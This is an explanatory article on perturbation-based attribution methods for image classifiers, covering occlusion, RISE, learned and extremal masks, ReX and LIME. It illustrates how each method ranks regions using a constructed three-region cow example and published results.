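# Perturbation-Based Explanations of Image Classifiers and Their Limits

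## What a perturbation explanation measures

A perturbation-based explanation of a single decision by an image classifier shows which parts of the image the output depends on. An investigator hides or alters part of the image, runs the classifier on the altered copy and records how much the output changes. Each alteration is called a perturbation. After many perturbations, the investigator usually combines the results into a heat map, which gives each pixel or region a number called an attribution. The best-known methods of this kind are occlusion maps, LIME, SHAP and RISE. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee counted 26 explanation methods, for images and other data, that work by removing parts of the input.

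Most image classifiers are deep neural networks, whose learned parameters do not give readable reasons for their decisions. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that the network is often proprietary too, particularly in healthcare, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Experiments on the image do not require access to the network's internals. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image network, had detected a cow. Their map placed the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep. They suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. This is plausible, but the map cannot test it, because it shows where the evidence is in the image and not how training led the network to treat it as evidence.

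### The class score as a function of what the image shows

A classifier takes an image x, a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and returns one number per class. The number for the class being explained is the class score, f(x). It can be a logit, which is the raw value for a class, or a probability, which the softmax step computes from all the logits so that the probabilities sum to one. Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability; Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define f as the logit. A class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so hiding a region that supports "sheep" may raise the probability of "cow" without changing the logit for "cow".

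The investigator next divides the image into regions: squares, single pixels, or superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per region, with 1 for a region that stays in view and 0 for a region that the investigator hides. Since the network needs a full grid of numbers, a hidden region cannot simply be absent. Something has to stand in its place, and that substitute is the baseline: a constant colour, blur, noise or generated content. If z is the mask, x′ the baseline image and ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, the masked copy is

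z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x′

and the class score of that copy is the basic quantity of the whole subject:

v(S) = the class score when the image shows only the regions in S, with the baseline everywhere else.

If N is the set of all regions, v(N) is the score of the original image and v(∅) is the score of the baseline alone. Covert and colleagues also require that v(S) depend only on the pixels in S. Blurring the regions outside S violates this condition, because coarse shapes in those regions remain visible.

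The meaning of v depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), replacing either input makes the output 0, so an even-handed rule gives each input a credit of one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), replacing the first input changes nothing because the substitute equals the original, so the second input gets all the credit. Both answers are correct, but the first decomposes f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) and the second decomposes f(1, 1) − f(1, 0).

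With d regions there are 2^d possible sets S. Fifty superpixels already give more than a million billion, so no method can query them all on a realistic image. The methods differ in which S they query and in how they combine the answers:

- Occlusion queries the full image and then every copy with one region hidden, d + 1 queries in all. The attribution of region i is v(N) minus v(N without i).
- RISE queries random sets and gives each region the average score of the sets that include it.
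- LIME also queries random sets, then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the mask. The fitted weights are the attributions.
- SHAP estimates the Shapley value, a region's average marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders in which the regions can come into view.

Covert and colleagues specify any perturbation method by three choices: how it removes a region, which model behaviour it records, and how it summarises the results. They class occlusion, RISE and the image version of LIME as making the same first two choices. Two maps of the same image can therefore differ, even when every recorded score is correct, only because one summary averages over masks that the other never used.

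### Three regions and eight masks

A constructed case makes this concrete. Its numbers come from a formula chosen for easy arithmetic, not from a real network. A photograph shows a cow on a lawn, and the investigator marks three regions: the ears E, the muzzle M and the grass G. Each is 1 when in view and 0 when hidden. The class score for "cow" is

v = 0.1 + 0.7 max(E, M) + 0.1 G

where max(E, M) equals 1 if the ears or the muzzle or both are in view.

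| E | M | G | Regions in view | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | grass | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | muzzle | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | muzzle, grass | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ears | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ears, grass | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ears, muzzle | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | all | 0.9 |

Grass adds 0.1 to the score whatever else is visible, but the effect of the ears depends on the muzzle. Hiding the ears lowers the score by 0.7 if the muzzle is also hidden and has no effect if the muzzle is visible. Measuring how much the ears matter therefore requires specifying the state of the muzzle or a rule for averaging over both states. The choice of queries matters for the same reason. Occlusion uses only the last row and the three rows with a single region hidden, where the scores are all 0.8 or 0.9, so it misses the two rows in which the score drops sharply.

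### Black-box and white-box access

Everything so far requires only black-box access, which means the investigator can submit inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, which also lets the investigator inspect the weights, activations and gradients and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors should have at least that much. But a method that uses only f works on any architecture, so an investigator can apply it unchanged when the developer replaces the network.

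What a black-box method never reads is the internal state, the activations that the network computes between input and output for a given image.

Black-box interfaces differ in how much output they return. Chockler and colleagues note that a proprietary system may reveal only the name of the top class. Suppose that in the constructed case "cow" comes first in the six rows at 0.8 or above and some other class comes first in the remaining two. An investigator with labels alone would record six ones and two zeros and would see no effect of the grass, because removing it never changes the label. Chockler and colleagues base their own method on whether the label stays the same. Their explanation is a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the original label when the rest of the image is masked.

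Gradient-based methods compute attributions from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. This derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to the pixel, without hiding any of the image. Some methods also use the activations of inner layers. Gradient-based methods usually need far fewer passes through the network than perturbation methods, but they need access to its gradients, which Casper and colleagues class as white-box and Chockler and colleagues class as grey-box.

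### Three things called correlation

A common objection is that perturbation methods show only correlations. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, by Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, presented at the 2024 WACV computer vision conference, says that these methods "focus on correlations between local perturbations of raw inputs and model output". That sentence cites RISE, LIME and occlusion, but not SHAP. The paper proposes intervening on connections inside the network instead. It also argues that attribution methods in general cannot explain a network's inner function and are susceptible to spurious correlations that the model learned in training. The force of the objection depends on whether "correlation" means an association between mask and score, a dependence among pixels, or a misleading cue that the classifier has learned.

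Over the eight masks of the constructed case, the average score is 0.85 when the ears are visible and 0.50 when they are hidden. The difference of 0.35 is an average causal effect of showing the ears, over these masks and with this baseline. In observational data, a common cause might drive both the ears' visibility and the score, but here the investigator sets each mask by choice or at random, as in a randomised trial. Game theorists call this difference of averages the Banzhaf value, which Covert and colleagues relate to RISE.

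In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and distinguish an object's true features from the values plugged into the algorithm. Their example has two binary features that are always equal in the data, with each value occurring half the time, and a function that returns the first feature and ignores the second. Observing that the second feature equals 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because the first must then be 1 too, but setting the second feature to 1 by hand, the same kind of intervention as hiding an image region, leaves the expected output at 1/2.

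**Dependence among pixels.** Neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, and photographs that contain a cow's ears usually contain its muzzle. This strong dependence does not undermine the causal reading of a mask, because covering the ears does not change the pixels of the muzzle. Chockler and colleagues illustrate this by laying random patches of colour over pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and showing that the uncovered pixels keep their values. The researchers allow that the assumption of causal independence may fail for models said to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict the class.

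Dependence between pixels makes some masked copies out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any training image, and it also lets a network compensate for missing regions. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. This dependence is distinct from the redundancy in the eight-mask table. The formula for v contains no probabilities, and its max(E, M) term would make ears and muzzle interchangeable even if the two never appeared together in a photograph. Two regions that always appear together could also each add a separate amount to the score.

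**Cues learned in training.** If cows in the training photographs mostly stand on grass, the classifier may come to treat grass as evidence for "cow". The cue is spurious, but removing the grass lowers the classifier's score by 0.1, so a map that marks the grass is correct. Petsiuk and colleagues also use the example of grass and cows. They add that comparing maps with human-drawn outlines would penalise a map for marking the road under a car, even when the road drove the decision. Ahmad and colleagues count spurious correlations in the model against attribution methods, but the classifier is partly at fault. Exposing such cues is among the best uses of a perturbation explanation, although showing where they came from requires the training data.

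Not everyone accepts the causal reading. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explicitly declines to make the separation that Janzing and colleagues draw, and builds the causal relations among real-world features into the explanation. Much of this dispute is about which effect is being measured. If the cow had stood on sand, the light and the shadows on its coat would also have differed. Hiding the grass shows how f responds when one block of numbers changes, but nothing about that photograph. Sarpong and Commey accept the causal reading of this narrower effect, since they too describe replacing absent features with reference values as a hard intervention.

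Casper and colleagues make a more practical criticism, that black-box explanation techniques are frequently misleading and can fail to identify causal relations between input features and output. This can happen even though each v(S) is exactly what the network returned for that masked copy. Errors arise when a few hundred masks stand in for a million billion possible ones, or when a grey patch has its own effect on the output and the map attributes that effect to the loss of the muzzle. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, but that guarantee covers the inputs people submit in practice, which rarely include a cow with a grey rectangle over its face. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies the same difficulty in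 Shapley values based on interventions.

Ahmad and colleagues' criticism is strongest when applied to the network's inner function. Intervening on the input can establish that the score depends on the ears, but not how the network produces that dependence. Chockler and colleagues build this limit into their formal model, which has one layer of variables for the pixels and a single internal node for the entire classifier. Two networks can produce the same eight scores even if one merges ears and muzzle into a single "head" feature in an early layer and the other keeps separate detectors for them until the last layer. Any method that uses only those scores must then give both networks the same attributions.

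## Hiding image regions with patches, random masks and learned masks

Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier finds the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, moved a grey square across test images and recorded the class probability at each position. They also recorded the activity of one feature map in layer 5, the grid of activations that a single learned filter produces across the image. Later papers use the term occlusion for moving the square and recording the class probability, which requires only the network's output and not its internal activations.

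### A grey square moved across the image

An occlusion map takes five steps:

1. Run the original image through the classifier and record the class score.
2. Place a square of fixed size in the top left corner and fill it with grey.
3. Run this copy and subtract its score from the original score. The result is the score drop for that position.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until the square has swept the whole image.
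5. Plot the drops as a heat map, with one value for each position.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same sweep and cites a 2014 variant that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

Zeiler and Fergus do not state the size of the square or the stride when they describe the experiment. Petsiuk and colleagues, who compared occlusion with RISE, used a square 64 pixels wide and a stride of 8. Their images were 224 pixels on each side, so the square had 21 positions across and 21 down, which makes 441 masked copies. A stride of one pixel would need 25,921. With a stride of 8, a pixel well inside the image lies under 64 different squares, and an investigator can average the drops for those squares to get one value for the pixel.

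Zeiler and Fergus show three examples. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active layer-5 feature map responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the most active map responded to faces, but the class probability was sensitive to a dog. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects within the scene. Three hand-picked images are weak evidence for this general claim, but the last two show that the feature map with the strongest response need not be the one that matters most for the class. Showing this required both the layer-5 reading and the occlusion map.

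In a follow-up experiment, Zeiler and Fergus measured how occlusion changed the network's internal activations. They took five frontal photographs of dogs, hid the same part of the face in each, and checked whether the activations moved in the same direction from one dog to the next. They scored the disagreement, so a lower number means a more consistent change. In layer 5 the score was about 0.07 for either eye and 0.08 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed patches. By layer 7 the gap had almost vanished (about 0.069 against 0.073). The network therefore seems to have treated one dog's left eye somewhat like another's in layer 5, and less so in layer 7, nearer the output. Five dogs are too few to show how general this is, but an occlusion map of the class score could not have revealed it at all, because such a map doesn't measure internal activations.

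### Deleting one region and inserting one region

In the constructed photograph of the cow, the score was v = 0.1 + 0.7 max(E, M) + 0.1 G, where E, M and G stand for the ears, muzzle and grass. Occlusion starts from the full image, where v is 0.9, and deletes one region at a time. Deleting either the ears or the muzzle leaves v at 0.9, because the other is still there. Deleting the grass lowers v to 0.8. The attributions are 0 for the ears, 0 for the muzzle and 0.1 for the grass, so the map highlights only the grass.

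An investigator can also start with the baseline image and insert one region at a time. The ears alone raise the score from 0.1 to 0.8, and so does the muzzle alone. The grass alone raises it to 0.2. The attributions are now 0.7 for the ears, 0.7 for the muzzle and 0.1 for the grass.

Both sets of numbers are exact. Deletion tests whether the score depends on a region when the rest of the image is visible, and insertion tests whether a region can raise the score on its own. Insertion can also miss relevant regions. If the score rose only when the ears and muzzle were both visible, inserting either one alone would change nothing, while deleting either one would remove the whole increase. Redundant evidence like that in the cow picture is common enough in photographs to need separate treatment later.

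The size of the square can also reverse the ranking. A square large enough to cover both the ears and the muzzle lowers the score by 0.7, from 0.9 to 0.2, and the head now outranks the grass. An even larger square that also covers the grass lowers the score by 0.8, but the map can no longer separate the head from the grass. A very small square may barely change the score, since the network can compensate for it. Nobody knows in advance how the evidence in a photograph clusters, so any single patch size is a guess.

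Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tried adapting the patch size automatically on about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. Their test, the pointing game, counts how often the highest point of a map falls on an object of the class in question. Ordinary occlusion scored 44.5%, and blurred circles of one fixed size scored 45.4%. A version that used circles of many sizes and selected the smallest from the most damaging tenth scored 42.3%. These figures suggest that choosing the smallest damaging patch is not an obvious improvement, but they do not prove that varying the size makes a map less faithful, because the pointing game rewards a map for landing on the object regardless of what the network used.

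### Random masks and the RISE average

RISE gives each pixel the average class score over random masks that leave it visible. Petsiuk and colleagues generate each mask in three moves:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (shown) with probability p or to 0 (hidden) otherwise. They used p = 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly.
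3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in a different place each time.

They multiply the image by each mask, run the masked copies and average the masks, weighting each by the score that its copy received. With K masks M₁, …, M_K, the attribution of pixel u is

a(u) ≈ (1 / (K p)) · Σ f(Mₖ ⊙ x) · Mₖ(u)

where the sum runs over the K masks. A pixel that tends to be visible when the score is high ends up with a high value.

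The coarse grid serves two purposes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking single pixels independently may act like an adversarial attack, in which slight changes to pixel values cause large swings in the score. It would also create 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, compared with 2 to the power of 49 for the grid. Interpolation avoids sharp edges, but it gives the masks values between zero and one, so many pixels are dimmed part of the way to black. Covert and colleagues show that, if these intermediate values are ignored, a pixel's RISE value is exactly the mean prediction when that pixel is included.

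When each region of the cow picture is shown half the time, the ears score 0.85, as calculated earlier from the eight masks, and the muzzle scores the same. The four masks that include the grass score 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.725. RISE therefore ranks the head above the grass, reversing the order given by single deletions. A region with no effect would score 0.675, the average over all eight masks, and the grass scores just 0.05 more. Only differences within a RISE map are informative, and a colour scale that starts at zero would hide most of them.

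The ranking also depends on p. The ears affect the score only when the muzzle is hidden, which happens with probability 1 − p, so showing the ears adds 0.7(1 − p) to the score on average. Showing the grass always adds 0.1. At p = 1/2 the ears add 0.35 and rank above the grass, but once p exceeds 6/7 the grass ranks higher. RISE ranks the regions as single deletion does when p approaches 1, because nearly everything is visible, and as single insertion does when p approaches 0. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of perturbations among the choices on which an attribution depends, and in this example changing p alone can switch the explanation for "cow" from the animal to the grass.

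Random sampling adds noise. In the constructed case, the true gap between ears and grass is 0.125. With 4,000 masks, the formula above estimates that gap with a standard error of about 0.016, small enough to rank the two regions reliably. With 40 masks, the standard error is 0.16, which is larger than the gap itself and makes the ranking unreliable. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many. Petsiuk and colleagues chose 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50 by experiment. Even with that many masks, they show failure cases in which background noise remains in the map, and they report more trouble when the objects in an image differ in size. On their own deletion and insertion scores, which a later section examines, RISE beat the sliding square with both networks.

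### Learning the mask

Occlusion and RISE fix their masks before seeing any result. Fong and Vedaldi instead search for one mask that is as informative as possible. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. They let each mask value m(u) range from 0 (fully hidden) to 1 (untouched) and minimise

λ · Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(the image perturbed according to m)

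The first term adds a penalty of λ for every hidden pixel, and the second falls as the perturbation lowers the class score. Without the penalty, there would usually be nothing to stop the search from hiding the whole image, which lowers the score but explains nothing. The preservation game reverses the task by searching for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest of the image is hidden.

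Suppose that hiding any one region of the cow picture adds a penalty of λ = 0.2 to the classifier's score. Hiding nothing gives a total of 0.9. Hiding the grass gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and hiding the ears and muzzle together gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the minimum. The deletion game therefore selects the pair that single deletions missed. With the same λ, the preservation game keeps only the ears or only the muzzle, since either is enough. These results depend on λ, and the deletion game hides everything if λ is below 0.1 and nothing if it is above 0.35.

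Real networks bring another difficulty. A search over thousands of mask values will exploit any weakness it can reach, and neural networks have many. When Fong and Vedaldi ran the search without further constraints, one mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, for a picture with a pole, left the pole alone and put sharp artefacts into the sky. These masks did lower the scores. They reveal how the network responds to peculiar patterns that almost never occur in photographs, which was not the question. Fong and Vedaldi therefore added three restraints:

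- They learned a coarse mask, 28 × 28 for the network GoogLeNet, and enlarged it to the size of the image.
- They added a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values.
- They shifted the mask by a few random pixels at each step, so that a pattern which works only in one exact position gains nothing.

They also preferred blur to constant colour or noise as the perturbation, because it creates fewer sharp contrasts.

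The search uses 300 steps of gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the score with respect to the mask. Although the paper's title refers to "Black Boxes", someone with only an input-output interface to the classifier cannot run the method as published.

One of the resulting masks, for an image labelled "chocolate sauce", marked a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each in turn and found that the spoon did matter more. They then looked through some of the class's training images and found what appeared to be more spoons than jars. This is a good way to use such a map, as a source of hypotheses to test with direct edits. In another case, a rival heat map marked the rear bumper of a truck, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of the truck class from 0.717 to 0.850.

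On the pointing game, though, the learned masks scored 37.5%, below plain occlusion at 44.5%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their method to do well there, since a minimal region may be a small part of an object or lie outside it. They also found that it failed to produce clear maps for very small objects, which they attributed to the area and smoothness penalties that help keep artefacts out of the masks.

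Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the earlier objective for adding up things that have no common unit: a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness. Different weights give different masks, and nothing says which is right. The dependence on λ in the cow picture is a small instance of this. Their remedy is to fix the area in advance and ask only for the best mask of that size:

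m_a = the smooth mask covering a fraction a of the image that gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred

They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest one at which the score reaches a chosen threshold, which in most of their experiments is the score of the original image. The mask at that area is the extremal perturbation. The search considers only masks built from soft-edged discs, so it no longer needs a smoothness penalty that has to be traded off against the score. To hold the area constant, the algorithm sorts the mask values and penalises any departure from a run of zeros followed by as many ones as the area requires.

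If the regions of the cow picture are equal in size, the best single region is the ears or the muzzle, with a score of 0.8. Reaching the full 0.9 takes two regions, the grass and either the ears or the muzzle. A threshold of 0.8 would have left out the grass. Replacing an obscure weight with a threshold that an investigator can state and defend is progress, but the investigator still has to choose the threshold.

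Fong and colleagues argue that an extremal mask is informative about a whole family of perturbations, because no smaller mask can reach the threshold. That holds if the search has found the true maximum for every area. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, and they tried only six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. In a separate test, they found that larger optimal masks scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to the extremal area, for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. For one picture of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image.

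### Smallest sufficient pixel sets

Chockler and colleagues use a tool called ReX to search for their label-preserving sets of pixels. Their formal definition also requires each set to be minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is enough to keep the label. Each pixel gets a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, or 0 if none does. If "cow" comes first whenever v is at least 0.8, as assumed earlier, the cow picture has two minimal sets, the ears alone and the muzzle alone. Ears and muzzle therefore get a responsibility of 1, and grass, which is in neither set, gets 0.

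Finding exact explanations is intractable. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set is one belongs to the co-NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. ReX approximates:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles and query their combinations, 14 apart from the full and the empty image.
2. Give each rectangle its responsibility. One that suffices alone gets 1, and two that suffice only together get 1/2 each.
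3. Cut the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat. If two are needed together, keep one intact while dividing the other.
4. Stop when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.
5. Do all this from 20 different random starting cuts and average the results into a ranking of pixels.
6. Add pixels to a masked image from the top of the ranking until the original label returns.

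The final set is sufficient, because the last query confirmed it, but it is only approximately minimal. The search also assumes that important pixels lie inside important rectangles, which could fail when the evidence is scattered. Chockler and colleagues mention adversarial images as a possible case but say they did not encounter the problem in practice.

They compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks and applied the final extraction step to every tool's map. These are the average sizes of the extracted sets on ImageNet, as a percentage of the image:

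| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| Grad-CAM (uses internal layers) | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |

ReX has the smallest sets throughout, but it is designed to minimise size, whereas RISE estimates an average score and does not guarantee the smallest set. ReX's developers also ran the comparison themselves, with every tool on default settings. Results on other measures are more mixed. LIME has a better insertion score than ReX on the ViT network (0.73 against 0.69 on ImageNet). On ECSSD, a set of complex scenes with outlined objects, 62% of the ReX explanation for ResNet50 lies inside the object, against 65% for LIME and 67% for Grad-CAM. ReX's strongest result is on pictures into which Chockler and colleagues had pasted an irrelevant patch without changing the label, where 97% of its explanation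 avoided the patch, compared with 88% for RISE.

Adding pixels to a sufficient set can change the label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug", the same label it gives the whole photograph. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (10 in one place in the paper, 20 in another) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. This does not contradict the 98.45% of Fong and colleagues, who compared masks optimised separately for each size. But the label can change somewhere between a sufficient set and the full image, so sufficiency holds for one exact background.

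A masked image can also keep its label with much lower confidence. Kelly and Chockler's sufficient set for a washbasin has a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. With a thousand classes, 0.04 can still be the top value. They therefore let the investigator set a minimum confidence. They also define necessary sets, which are minimal sets whose masking changes the label while the rest of the image stays visible. For the cow, the only necessary set is the ears and muzzle together. For the washbasin, a set that is both sufficient and necessary reached a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full image, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original 0.6 took 82% of the picture. An explanation that large explains little, which suggests that not every decision has a compact one.

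### Which question, and at what price

The table shows how each method applies to the cow picture and how many passes through the network it needs for one real image at the settings given above.

| Method | Question | Answer for the cow | Passes | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How much does the score fall without this patch? | grass first | 442 | class score |
| RISE | What is the average score when this pixel is visible? | ears and muzzle tie, grass lower | 4,000–8,000 | class score |
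| Learned deletion mask | Which small region does the score depend on? | ears and muzzle together | 300, forward and back | gradients |
| Extremal perturbation | What is the least area that restores the score? | ears or muzzle, plus grass | 9,600, forward and back | gradients |
| ReX | Which few pixels keep the label? | ears or muzzle | about 2,000 | top label |

The figure of 9,600 for extremal perturbations comes from running 1,600 steps for each of six areas. The figure for ReX is an estimate for an easy image, in which one quarter of each piece is always enough. It counts seven rounds of 14 queries from each of 20 starting cuts and excludes the extraction step. Refinement takes longer when the evidence is spread over several rectangles, and Chockler and colleagues prove only that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels.

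The number of passes only roughly predicts running time. The masks of occlusion and RISE do not depend on earlier results, so a graphics card can process them in large batches, while each step of a learned mask must wait for the one before. On the hardware of Chockler and colleagues, RISE took about 10 seconds per image and ReX about 4, or 6 with extraction. Occlusion and RISE can also use one set of masked copies to map several classes, such as "cow" and "sheep", because every pass returns the scores of all classes. The table does not show this advantage over learned masks, which need a new search for each class.

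The access requirements in the last column often determine which methods an investigator outside the company that owns the model can use. Learned masks require gradients. If the interface returns only a label, RISE lacks the scores it uses as weights, but ReX works unchanged. Labels are also enough to reproduce one plot from the original occlusion study, in which Zeiler and Fergus recorded the most probable label for each position of the square.

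## Fitting a linear model to masked copies with LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses the coefficients of a linear model as attributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for classifiers of any kind. The classifier's score can be a probability or a yes-or-no indicator, so LIME can also run on an interface that returns only the top label.

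Their idea was that a simple model might match a complicated one in a small neighbourhood of a single input, even if it fails elsewhere. They look for the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g predicts the classifier f on the perturbed copies, π gives more weight to copies near the original, and Ω grows with the complexity of g. For images, g is linear in the mask.

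### From superpixels to coefficients

lime, the reference implementation in Python, has default settings that many investigators never change. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what it does with them:

1. Cut the image into superpixels with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. Their photographs gave about 60 superpixels on average.
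2. Draw 1,000 random masks, in which each superpixel stays visible with probability 1/2.
3. Fill each hidden superpixel with its own mean colour.
4. Run the copies through the classifier and record the class scores.
5. Weight each copy by how close its mask is to the mask of the full image.
6. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores.
7. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

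Step 6 chooses an intercept β₀ and one coefficient βⱼ for each superpixel j so as to minimise

Σₖ πₖ (vₖ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zₖⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

Here vₖ is the score of copy k, zₖⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible in that copy and 0 otherwise, and πₖ is the copy's weight. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls all coefficients towards zero with a strength λ that is 1 by default. Garreau and Mardaoui neglect the penalty in their analysis because it sums over only about a hundred coefficients, while the first term sums over a thousand copies.

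Like occlusion and RISE, LIME can use one set of masked copies to explain several classes, though it needs a separate linear fit for each. Ribeiro and colleagues show this on a photograph that Google's Inception network labeled "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have.

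The calculation in the 2016 paper differs somewhat from the one in the software. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out hidden superpixels, varied the number of visible ones at random, and suggested Euclidean distance for images. They also limited the explanation to ten superpixels, which they selected with the lasso, a regression penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Among other packages, tidymodels distributes an R version that cuts the image into 50 superpixels and fills the hidden ones with grey, and Xplique's *Lime* draws only 150 copies. Readers therefore can't tell which regression produced a "LIME map" unless the investigator reports these settings.

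### What "local" means

The reference implementation measures the cosine distance between a mask and the mask of the full image. For zeros and ones, this distance depends only on the share s of superpixels that remain visible:

d = 1 − √s and π = exp(−d² / (2ν²))

The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default. A small width favours copies with little hidden, and a large one treats all copies alike.

| Superpixels visible | Distance d | Weight π |
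|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The kernel gives more weight to copies near the original, but random sampling produces almost none of them. Nearly all sampled copies have about half of their superpixels hidden, and a copy with exactly half hidden still has half the weight of the original. With 100 superpixels, about 95% of random masks leave between 40 and 60 visible, which gives weights between 0.34 and 0.67. Masks that hide fewer than ten almost never occur.

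The copies are even further from the original in pixel distance. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that the Euclidean distance between LIME's copies and the original ImageNet photographs was about 0.7 times the length of the original image vector. Replacing a random half of an image with black would give almost exactly that distance, since √½ is about 0.71. In LIME, a copy's closeness to the original depends on how many regions are hidden, so a copy can count as local and still look very unlike the photograph.

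Another drawback of counting regions is that hiding the whole sky adds as much distance as hiding one eye. *Image Segmentation*, from the documentation of visualime, another LIME implementation, warns that cosine distance between masks is a poor measure when segments differ greatly in size, and recommends computing distances between the images instead.

### The cow picture as a regression

Suppose that the investigator shows each region of the cow picture independently with probability p, weights all copies equally and leaves out the penalty. The score is v = 0.1 + 0.7 max(E, M) + 0.1 G. For zeros and ones, max(E, M) equals E + M − EM, and only the product EM is not already linear. It can be split as follows:

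EM = pE + pM − p² + (E − p)(M − p)

Substituting this into the score gives

v = (0.1 + 0.7p²) + 0.7(1 − p)E + 0.7(1 − p)M + 0.1 G − 0.7(E − p)(M − p)

The last term averages zero and is uncorrelated with E, M and G, because the investigator shows the regions independently. It therefore becomes the residual in the least-squares fit, and the other terms form the fitted line. Ears and muzzle each get a coefficient of 0.7(1 − p), and grass gets 0.1 at every p. These are the same average effects that determined the RISE ranking, so the LIME ranking depends on p in the same way. The ears and muzzle get 0.35 each at p = 0.5 but only 0.07 at p = 0.9, which is less than the grass gets.

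To imitate showing each region independently with a fixed probability, a kernel would have to multiply the weight by the same factor for every additional hidden region. LIME's actual kernel does not do this, because of the square root in its cosine distance. Tan and colleagues instead write the kernel as exp(−h/σ²) for h hidden regions, which does meet the requirement, and show that it amounts to showing each region with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). A width σ of about 0.67 would correspond to p = 0.9.

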